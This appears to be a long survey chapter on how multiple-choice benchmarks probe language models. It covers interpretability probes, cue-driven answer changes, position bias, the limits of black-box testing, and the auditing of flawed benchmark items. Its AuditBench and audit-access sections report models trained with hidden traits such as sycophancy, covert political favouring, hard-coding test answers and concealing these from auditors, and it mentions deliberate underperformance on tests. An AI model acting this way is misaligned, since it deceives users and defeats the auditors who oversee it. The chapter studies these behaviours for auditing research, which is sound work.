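On items a model answers correctly, the correct option and the chosen option are the same, so a probe cannot distinguish them. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the gold answer and another to predict the model's choice. The table compares the models' accuracy with the first probe's. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and BBQ-Age tests stereotypes about age.

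| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe on Llama | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| MMLU, STEM subjects | 54.7% | 54.9% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 32.6% | 36.7% | 47.8% | 50.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 89.2% | 83.2% | 92.5% |

Park and colleagues conclude that models often encode a correct answer that they do not give. There is almost no sign of this on ARC and the MMLU science subjects, so when a model gets one of those questions wrong, a simple probe probably couldn't find the correct answer either.

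The large gaps are harder to interpret because the researchers trained the probe on labelled items from each benchmark, which the model did not get. Like the classifiers that learned to answer from the options alone, the probe may have learned what correct answers in that benchmark tend to look like. For example, "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of BBQ's questions, but Llama chose it on only 13% to 27% of questions. A probe could do much better by learning how often that answer is correct.

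Park and colleagues also adjusted the models' states so that the part that predicts the choice matched the part that predicts the gold answer. Accuracy improved, and the adjustment partly carried over to free-text answers and to other tasks that need similar skills. This is evidence that the probes learned more than patterns specific to one benchmark.

### How a misleading cue reaches the letter

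Planted cues, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B, also appear to work through a few heads. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave four families of open models factual questions with and without a passage arguing for a wrong option. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the difference between the two conditions. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and successful persuasion redirected their attention to the wrong one. In Llama 3, the output of the main head fell into four clusters, one for each option, and jumped from one cluster to another when the model changed its answer.

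Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, compared four types of cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a solved example that repeats the question with a wrong answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they reset eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. In a larger Qwen model, the effect was spread over more heads. Cues that look like different biases from the outside can therefore share a mechanism, at least in multiple choice; the same heads had only a modest role in free-form answers.

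The heads were present before the models had any training as assistants, but later training affected how strongly the cues worked. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues had a larger effect after the final stage of reinforcement learning than just before it, while the model's confidence on the same questions without a cue did not reliably change. Two versions of a model could therefore know the same amount and still respond differently to a suggestive prompt.

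Gupta and colleagues also warn against reading too much into attention patterns. A head may attend to the letter B because the model is already about to answer B. They therefore base their causal claims on experiments that change the heads, and use attention patterns only for description.

### Where position bias may come from

A model's preference for a letter or a place in the list could arise at several points in this process. In GPT-2, it comes partly from the feed-forward blocks. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, Li and Gao greatly reduced the model's bias towards A by changing a single weight vector. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' own tests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured A at layer 20 before settling on an answer, possibly because "A" is a common token in text. In Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images, Rosenthal and colleagues found four attention heads whose attention to the labels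 depended on which set of labels the prompt used.

Position bias may also come from the causal mask. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) cites an argument that the mask inherently favours earlier tokens, because later layers draw on them repeatedly. It also cites work that found more attention to the beginning and end of a prompt than to the middle. In its own experiments, in several languages, the favoured position depended on the model and the language, and was not always the first. The mask alone therefore can't explain which position a given model prefers.

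The mask has a clearer effect when a question comes with a passage. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on four reading benchmarks. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the options and 54.5% when it came after them, which is about the same as with no passage. When the passage comes last, the mask prevents the states at the options from containing any information from it.

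Several checks support this explanation. Models whose tokens can draw on later text showed almost no gap between the two orders. When the passage came first, blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy to 42.5%. When the passage came last, copying in the options' states from the passage-first order raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points, and a tester can do this without access to the model's weights.

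Moving the passage to the end lowered scores by 22.4 points when the gold answer was A but only 9.9 points when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that the drop is smaller for D because D is closest to the passage. But the model can't use the passage while processing any of the options that come before it, so it is unclear why closeness would matter. The same pattern would appear if models tend to choose D when they are unsure. Comparing how often they choose each letter in the two orders would help to show which explanation is right.

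Position preferences can also affect the tests that models write. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that probes reading a model's internal state as it writes a question can predict, better than chance, where the model will put the correct answer.

### What this adds to the behavioural evidence

Black-box results had already suggested that choosing the wrong content and giving the wrong label are separate errors. These results include Chinchilla's different scores for letters and for text, and accuracy on the colour task. The internal studies also show the order of the steps and roughly where in the model symbol binding happens.

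Probes could help explain why a model's answer changes when the options are reordered. Suppose a model picks steel in one order of the spoon item and glass in another. If a probe decodes steel after the last option both times, the model probably made its mistake when converting steel into a letter. If the probe decodes glass the second time, the change came earlier. Wong and colleagues did not examine position bias, so this use of their probes is untested.

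Neither kind of evidence yet explains why a model preferred steel. Kamath and colleagues found some evidence about how a model judges whether an answer is correct, using yes-or-no questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow, certain heads responded directly to whether "banana" and "yellow" fit together. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. If multiple-choice answers work the same way, a model could recognise a correct option without being able to produce it. This would help explain why models often score higher when given options, but Kamath and colleagues did not test that.

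Most of these findings come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many come from questions that a young child could answer. The behaviour they are meant to explain may also be weaker in larger models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that position bias was pronounced below 32 billion and almost absent in models that reason before answering.

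Long reasoning also changes what researchers need to explain. In nearly all of these experiments, the model had to produce a letter immediately, so it judged the options and found the matching label in a single pass through its layers. A reasoning model might write "steel conducts heat best, so the answer is C" before it gives its final answer. The last step could then be copying a letter from its own text, and studying that step would reveal little about how the model chose steel.

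## What outputs alone can establish

A tester who sees only the letters a closed model outputs cannot fully determine how the model chose them, however many questions the tester asks, because two different procedures can give the same answer to every question.

Two different procedures would solve the spoon item. One gives each material a conductivity score and picks the highest. The other compares the first two materials, keeps the better conductor, compares that with the third, and so on down the list. Both pick steel, and both would pick the best conductor from any other list in any order, so the answer letters alone can't distinguish them. Someone who could watch the steps would see the difference by the second option, when the comparing procedure has a winner so far and the scoring procedure has only two scores.

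Mistakes can distinguish procedures that give the same answers when they work perfectly. Suppose each comparison in the second procedure has a 5% chance of going wrong. The best conductor must win three comparisons if it is at A but only one if it is at D, so the procedure would choose it 86% of the time at A and 95% at D. But a model that scores each material separately and is slightly biased toward the letter D could produce a similar pattern.

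### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It handles each later sentence the same way. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

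A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, calls the argument unsound and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its processing. Testers don't need to settle this dispute about what intelligence is. They need only the more modest point that a lookup table and a reasoner could give the same replies.

A lookup table for a multiple-choice benchmark is easy to build. Covering the 14,032 MMLU items in the 2024 study, each in all 24 orders, takes 336,768 rows, each containing one letter. The resulting program would score 100%, with a flip rate and an RStd of 0, but could not answer a reworded item. A table that also covered new items would be impossibly large. Even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, though few of them would be real questions. Good results on newly written items therefore rule out a pure lookup table, but only when combined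 with a fact about the model's internals, namely that its memory is limited.

### Ruling strategies out

Outputs are better at eliminating explanations than at confirming them. If a proposed strategy predicts steel and the model reliably picks glass, the strategy is wrong, at least for that item. If the model picks steel, every strategy that predicted steel is still possible. Bayes' rule expresses this as a change in the odds between two strategies:

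new odds = old odds × p(answers | strategy 1) / p(answers | strategy 2)

On the original spoon item, "compare conductivity" and "pick the only metal" both predict steel, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't favour either. Suppose that with copper in place of glass, a model that compares conductivity would pick copper 90% of the time, while one that looks for the only metal would find two and pick copper half the time. A single copper answer then multiplies the odds in favour of "compare conductivity" by 1.8. Choosing the better conductor on all of ten similar items multiplies them by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357.

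The formula compares only the strategies included in it, so a third strategy might fit the ten answers equally well. A model may also use different strategies on different items, so refuting one strategy on ten items about heat does not show that the model never uses it on other items.

### How much a letter can reveal

The amount of information in an answer limits how many explanations it can eliminate. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the tester expects letter i with probability pᵢ, the average information in the reply is

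H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The letter a model picks on a four-option question carries at most 2 bits of information (log₂ 4), when the tester considers all four letters equally likely. Predictable answers carry less. If the tester expects the gold letter 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the average is about 0.85 bits. Even at 2 bits each, a model's letters for all 14,032 MMLU items would fit into about 3.5 kilobytes, roughly a page or two of plain text.

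Two bits per item can still distinguish many strategies if the tester chooses the items well. Ten items allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, answer patterns, so in principle they could separate a million strategies if each produced a different pattern. On an ordinary benchmark, most plausible strategies choose the gold answer most of the time, so a thousand such items may separate them less well than ten designed for the purpose. Token probabilities and reasoning traces carry far more than two bits, though a trace may leave out what decided the answer.

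Sampling sets another limit. Suppose a tester runs n independent random trials and sees no failures. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model never fails in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. Having no failures in 3,000 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day for a service that answers a million questions a day. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

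The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn at random from the same population as users' questions. Four rotations of 750 items give 3,000 prompts, but these are not independent trials, because a model that handles one rotation of an item well will probably handle the other three. Benchmark items are also not a random sample of what users ask. If a failure depends on a rare phrase, random questions may never include it, and some inserted behaviours are provably undetectable with any feasible number of queries. That result, like the impossibility theorem for attribution scores, concerns the worst case, and ordinary habits such as preferring the letter A are much easier to find.

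### When a wrong letter hides knowledge

Outputs can also make a model look less able than it is. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular test. Infants of six to nine months can't yet talk, but they look towards objects when someone names them, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models. They use the psychologists' term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. One of their comparisons resembles a two-option multiple-choice item. They first checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Then they asked the model which sentence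 was more grammatical and told it to answer 1 or 2. A model could pass the first test and fail the second because it misunderstood the instruction or could not link a sentence to its number.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the cost of the extra demands as a difference in log odds, where a is accuracy:

demand gap = ln[a_low / (1 − a_low)] − ln[a_high / (1 − a_high)]

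The labels "low" and "high" refer to the test's demands. A model with 80% accuracy on the easier format and 60% on the harder one has a log-odds gap of 1.39 − 0.41, or 0.98.

They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on grammar, word prediction, number patterns and trick questions that invite an intuitive wrong answer. The gap tended to shrink as models grew, and this trend was statistically significant for everything except the trick questions. The gap also shrank as a single model, OLMo 7B, was trained, with the low-demand tests detecting its abilities earlier. The Pythia and OLMo models were exceptions on the "1 or 2" grammar prompt, where they stayed close to chance at every size tested, so their gap had little room to shrink.

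A wrong letter from a small model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, especially since models seem to choose an option first and then find its letter. The format is less likely to be the cause for the largest current models, although Hu and Frank tested only base models and could not include closed ones. If a model picks glass on the spoon item, the tester can ask the question without labels and see whether it writes "steel". If the model fails in several formats, it is more likely to lack the knowledge, but it might still answer correctly in a format that nobody tried.

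Giving a model a fixed set of answers makes the task less demanding but not necessarily a better test. Hu and Frank acknowledge that the answers may introduce artefacts of their own, and prompts that contain only the choices, without the question, show how useful these artefacts can be to a model.

### Predicting mistakes from follow-up questions

Some uses of a language model don't require knowing how it works. A hospital that uses a model to answer medical questions, for example, may mainly want a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, NeurIPS 2025) tests whether a model's outputs alone can provide that warning.

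After the model answers, their method asks it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. The method records the probability of "yes" for each question instead of taking the reply at face value:

zⱼ = p(yes | original question, answer, follow-up question j)

A linear predictor then learns a weight for each zⱼ from examples where the researchers know whether the model was right. Its inputs also include two direct measures of the model's confidence and, for tasks with a fixed set of answers, the probabilities of those answers.

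Sam and colleagues compared a black-box predictor with a white-box one that reads the model's hidden state at the last token. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Llama 3 8B, follow-ups | Llama 3 8B, hidden state | Llama 3 70B, follow-ups | Llama 3 70B, hidden state |
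|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open factual questions) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
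| DHate (spotting hate speech) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

When a 3-billion-parameter Llama is included, the follow-up questions worked better than the hidden state in 12 of 21 cases. Their advantage was clearest on tasks with open answers. On CommonsenseQA, the task closest to an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark, the hidden state worked better for the two smaller models and slightly worse for the largest.

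The follow-up predictor also transferred better. When Sam and colleagues trained both predictors on SQuAD and applied them to Natural Questions, the follow-up predictor scored 0.90 and the hidden-state predictor scored 0.49, which is no better than chance. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a predictor trained on it can easily fit patterns that are specific to its training data.

These results show that a simple black-box method can beat a simple white-box one, but not that a model's outputs contain more information than its internals. The model computes every "yes" probability from its internal activations, and a researcher with the weights could ask the same 50 questions and read the activations as well. The white-box predictor here had only one state from one position, while the black-box one could draw on dozens of further runs of the model.

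The method works less well on closed models, where testers need it most. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.68 and 0.71 on the two open-answer tasks, and other black-box methods sometimes did better. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were 0.77 and 0.73. When an interface returns no probabilities, the tester can estimate them by repeating each question, which lowered the score by less than 0.02 in one test with GPT-3.5.

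Predicting whether an answer is correct is also different from explaining it. Sam and colleagues treat the "yes" probabilities as abstract inputs and do not claim that they describe the model's reasoning. Replacing the follow-up questions with sentences unrelated to the task still provided a useful signal, though usually a weaker one. A predictor of this kind might correctly predict that the model's answer to the spoon item is wrong without showing whether the model misjudged conductivity, ignored the soup or mixed up two letters.

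### Searching for planted traits

Researchers rarely know the true explanation of a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to judge methods for finding one. They can test a method by training a trait into a model and checking whether an auditor using the method discovers it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 traits, such as flattering the user, agreeing with users who are wrong, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each trait using either example conversations or documents describing the trait, and used two ways of training the models not to confess. The combinations gave 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

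The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could question the model and use an extra tool. It ended by making ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them correctly described the trait. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

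White-box tools did worse overall than black-box tools. On models that had learned their trait from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing, five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. With the stronger training, the agent did worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone. No tool of either kind helped much with the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had received the stronger training.

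The black-box tools' lead may partly reflect how the researchers planted the traits. A model trained on documents about its own trait may reproduce similar text when it has to continue a document. Traits that arise in ordinary training would leave no such documents. The scores also measure the agent together with the tool, because the agent did not use some of the evidence it received. For a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, one white-box tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

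Some of these "black-box" tools also need more access than an ordinary chat window allows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a related comparison, likewise counts any method that only feeds in text and samples more text as black-box, even if it has the model continue a half-written user message. The advantage of black-box tools also doesn't hold for every kind of trait. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, a trait that would directly distort a benchmark score.

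The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried a different black-box design, in which an agent looks for differences between two models. In one set of tests, a hidden instruction made one model behave oddly under a certain condition. The agent was better at finding the behaviour than the condition. In one case, the model replied in French to prompts of under 30 words, but the agent reported that it did so for prompts under about 175 characters. The team gave this answer full credit, which was reasonable because the two rules agree on most ordinary English prompts. A prompt of 20 very long words would distinguish the two rules, but only someone who had thought of both would have a reason to try it.

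The agent also missed a trait that other researchers had trained into a small Gemma model, assuming that the user is female. It reported instead that the model wrote shorter, plainer answers than the original, and spot checks suggested that such differences were real. A black-box search can therefore find true facts about a model and still miss the one the auditor most needed.

### How much access an audit needs

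How far outputs can be trusted also matters for policy, because outside auditors have generally had only black-box access to new models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should have more access. They distinguish black-box access from grey-box access (limited internal information), white-box access, and "outside-the-box" access (training data, documentation and the developer's own test results). They count sampling probabilities as grey-box, so by their definitions many tests in the MCQA literature already go beyond black-box access.

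Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether the model or a filter refused a request. With access to the weights, they could search for failures more efficiently, or train the model a little more to see whether a hidden ability comes back.

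Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. If a model's activations contained no trace of whether a user is liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence that it doesn't pander to the user's politics than any number of harmless replies. The logic is sound, but such cases may be rare, because a capable model will usually represent a user's stated politics in order to follow the conversation. An auditor who finds this information still has to learn what the model does with it, and one who doesn't find it might only have used too simple a classifier to search for it.

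*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this gives concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves in practice. Auditors can choose their own inputs and use the same test on systems with very different internals. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

The two positions are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. Which one matters more depends on the claim under test. If a developer reports 90% on MMLU and an auditor wants to know whether the score holds when the options are reordered, the auditor needs only the model's outputs. If the auditor suspects that the model saw the test items in training, the training data would be better evidence than either answer letters or activations. Passing every test is not enough to establish that a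 model will never follow a user's wrong suggestion. The weak results for white-box tools in AuditBench are not a reason to deny auditors the weights, because auditors who have the weights can also use black-box tools.

### Several explanations of one network

White-box evidence should meet the same standard. If several strategies can fit the outputs on 3,000 prompts without error, it is fair to ask whether an internal explanation that passes its tests is the only one that would.

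Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to examine completely. One of them computes XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both formulas give the same output for every input, but their intermediate steps differ. When a and b are both 1, both intermediate steps return 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second. Looking inside the network should reveal which formula it uses.

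The researchers tried two common approaches. In the first, they searched for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole job with everything else removed, and then worked out what each unit computes. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. In the second, they started with a candidate formula and searched for places in the network that act like its steps, checking the match by changing activations and comparing the effects. They tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

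These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations, because Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two different sets of units as two incompatible explanations. Still, the network passed the test for two different formulas, so the test could not show which one it used. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

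Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to language models, which are vastly larger and learn from much richer data, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to disappear. There is some evidence that it persists in larger networks. In one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also discuss a more pragmatic position, that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. On that view, an account of the attention heads that produce a letter has to predict what the model will do with new labels and layouts, much as a black-box account does. Lieberum and colleagues made one such check when they tested Chinchilla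 with random letters as labels.

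## Auditing benchmarks and publishing the results

When a strong model misses an easy item, the item may be flawed. The spoon question would be flawed if its answer key listed glass as correct, or if "the silver one" were a distractor, since silver conducts heat better than steel. Testers can therefore use black-box methods to check benchmarks as well as models.

### BenchMarker's three checks

Teachers have long had rules for writing multiple-choice questions, but the makers of AI benchmarks often ignore them. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 papers that introduced such benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. They released a toolkit of the same name that uses language models as judges to look for three kinds of flaw.

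The first is contamination. The program searches the web for the question with its gold answer, and a judge decides whether any page it finds contains the item in the same or nearly the same words. A page explaining that steel conducts heat well wouldn't count, because a model could learn only the fact from it, not the test item. An item's presence online doesn't prove that it was in a model's training data, but models that can search the web could also find it during a test.

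The shortcut check builds on the choices-only prompts of the 2024 suite. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 see the options alone, choose one and guess the question. A judge then compares the guess with the real question, and the majority result decides:

shortcut = (gold answer found from the options alone) and (guessed question does not match the original)

Suppose a model picks steel and guesses that the question asks which material conducts heat best. The item passes because the model has roughly worked out what the question was about. If the model picks steel but guesses that the question is about magnets, the tool flags the item.

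To check for writing errors, the toolkit applies 19 rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams, each with its own prompt. The rules require, among other things, a clear question, plausible distractors and exactly one best answer. Some rules suit students better than models. For example, one forbids "none of the above", an option that several researchers have added to items to make elimination less useful.

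### How well the judges agree with people

Balepur and colleagues compared the judges with 8,042 human judgements. They took 4,123 from an earlier study of student exams and made the other 3,919 themselves. The table shows the best search-and-judge combination for contamination and the best single judge for the other checks. The "constant answer" column gives the accuracy of always answering "flawed" or always answering "not flawed", whichever is higher.

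| Check | Human judgements | Judge's accuracy | Constant answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 229 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 271 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Writing errors, AI benchmarks | 3,419 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Writing errors, student exams | 4,123 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The judge's agreement with people is modest. On the student exams, where errors are rare, a program that never reported an error would agree with people more often than the judge does. People had also found online 86% of the items that the contamination check flagged, but judging from the published figures, the check caught only about 56% of the items that people found.

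The human annotators judged only whether the guessed question matched the original. A kappa of 0.61 therefore shows that the judge compares questions fairly well, but not that the models took a shortcut on the items it flagged.

Small error rates also add up over 19 rules. If a judge wrongly reported each rule as broken 5% of the time, independently, about a quarter of flawless items would appear to break two or more. The tool is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for rejecting individual items, and its makers advise against using it without human review.

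### The audit of 12 benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues then ran the toolkit on up to 1,000 test items from each of 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of TruthfulQA and 45% of MMLU online. The average HellaSwag item broke about eight of the 19 writing rules (44%). In seven of the benchmarks, over 90% of items appeared to break at least two rules, enough for education researchers to consider an item unacceptable. Benchmarks based on student exams had far fewer writing errors but turned up online more often, partly because students use old exam questions as flashcards.

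The shortcut rule made the largest difference on TruthfulQA. The models could find the gold answer from the options alone on 83% of its items, but only 6% remained after the tool set aside the items whose question they had also guessed. The 83% is the relevant figure for judging whether a high score proves that a model read the questions, while the 6% is an estimate of how often models answer correctly by bypassing what the item is meant to test.

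That estimate could be too low, because a model may choose an option first and then invent a question to fit it. It could also be too high, because it counts lucky guesses as shortcuts. If three models guessed independently on four-option items with no cues, at least two would be right 16% of the time, and they would rarely guess the question. MMLU's shortcut rate was 12%, so luck might account for much of it.

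Ten models also answered the items with the questions included. Averaged over the benchmarks, they scored 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 84% on the rest, and they scored lower on the items with more errors in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds. The evidence on contamination is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The models averaged 78% on items found online and 76% on the others, and they scored higher on the items found online in only four of the 12 benchmarks.

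Removing either the contaminated items or the items with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing the items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth, a bigger change than removing items at random produced. The top three had started within 1.3 points of one another, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them.

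The analysis may be circular. Gemini models checked questions against 12 of the 19 writing rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model used for seven of those. If a judge tends to flag questions it can't answer as unclear, removing the flagged questions would remove some of that judge's mistakes. Repeating the analysis with judges from outside the ranking would test this.

### Repairs that add new flaws

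Other researchers have repaired some of these benchmarks, and Balepur and colleagues checked the results. In GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, the share of items with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding distractors written by language models. The share of items with a distractor that is also correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the gold answer to a question about the change in an element's atomic number is "zero", and a distractor reads "does not change". Both answers are correct, but only "zero" is scored as correct, and knowledge of chemistry doesn't help a model choose between them.

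The added distractors may be no worse individually than the old ones, though, since a longer list gives more chances for one to be correct by mistake. A ten-option item has nine distractors instead of three. If each were as likely to be correct by mistake as in MMLU, the share of affected items would rise from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9³), more than the audit found.

Using models' answers to choose the questions can also favour some models over others. MMLU-Pro's makers filtered MMLU's questions this way. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) found that the order of models changed more on the MMLU questions that passed the filter than on random or equally difficult samples. The changes were mainly among models scoring near chance and among relatives of Llama 2, which had half the votes in the filter.

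Asking a language model to fix the items doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.2 was given TruthfulQA items and a list of the writing errors in each. Its rewrites lowered the share of items with two or more errors from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a new error.

### Finding wrong answer keys

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors, based on 5,700 questions that researchers re-annotated. In the virology sample, 57% had errors. Checking all 14,000 or so questions by hand would be expensive, as Truong points out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, so researchers look for ways to pick out the suspicious ones first.

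Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to find errors in MMLU's answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key's. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The re-annotation project had already caught 34 of the 63 errors, and the rest were new.

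One of the questions is about how US net exports and GDP change when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

Unanimity is a precise signal here, but it misses many wrong keys. The re-annotation project had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them.

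Checking the questions that every model misses also finds the errors that matter least for rankings, because correcting the key raises all the scores equally. It can't find errors on questions that divide the models, and those can change the order. In their study of medical benchmarks, Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 review the keys for both kinds of question. It flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 of their models missed, and for 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed.

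With a looser threshold, most flagged questions have correct answer keys. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question if at least half the models chose the same option and it differed from the key. An automated check of 998 flagged questions found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so 12 matching answers are much weaker evidence than 12 independent ones. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers questions about images, measured this for three models. When two of them were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the pairing of items. Reviewers can use agreement to choose which questions to check, but someone still has to check the answer key against a source.

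### Item response theory

Counting votes treats all models alike, although a strong model's objection should probably count for more. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version,

p(model m answers item i correctly) = σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability. The item's discrimination, aᵢ, measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 3, models with abilities of 1 and −1 answer it correctly 95% and 5% of the time. If the discrimination is 1, they do so 73% and 27% of the time, so a single answer reveals less about which model is better. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that two models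 with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on items with different discrimination.

When the answer key for a question is wrong, better models agree with it less often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks. For each question, they fitted one curve on which very strong models always match the key and another on which they never do, then compared the fits. Of the 200 questions for which the second curve fitted best relative to the first, 95% had wrong keys.

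That figure comes from a test that partly compares models with models, because GPT-5.4 used several other models' opinions to decide which answer keys were wrong. The theory also added only a little at the top of the list, since counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key reached 91.5%.

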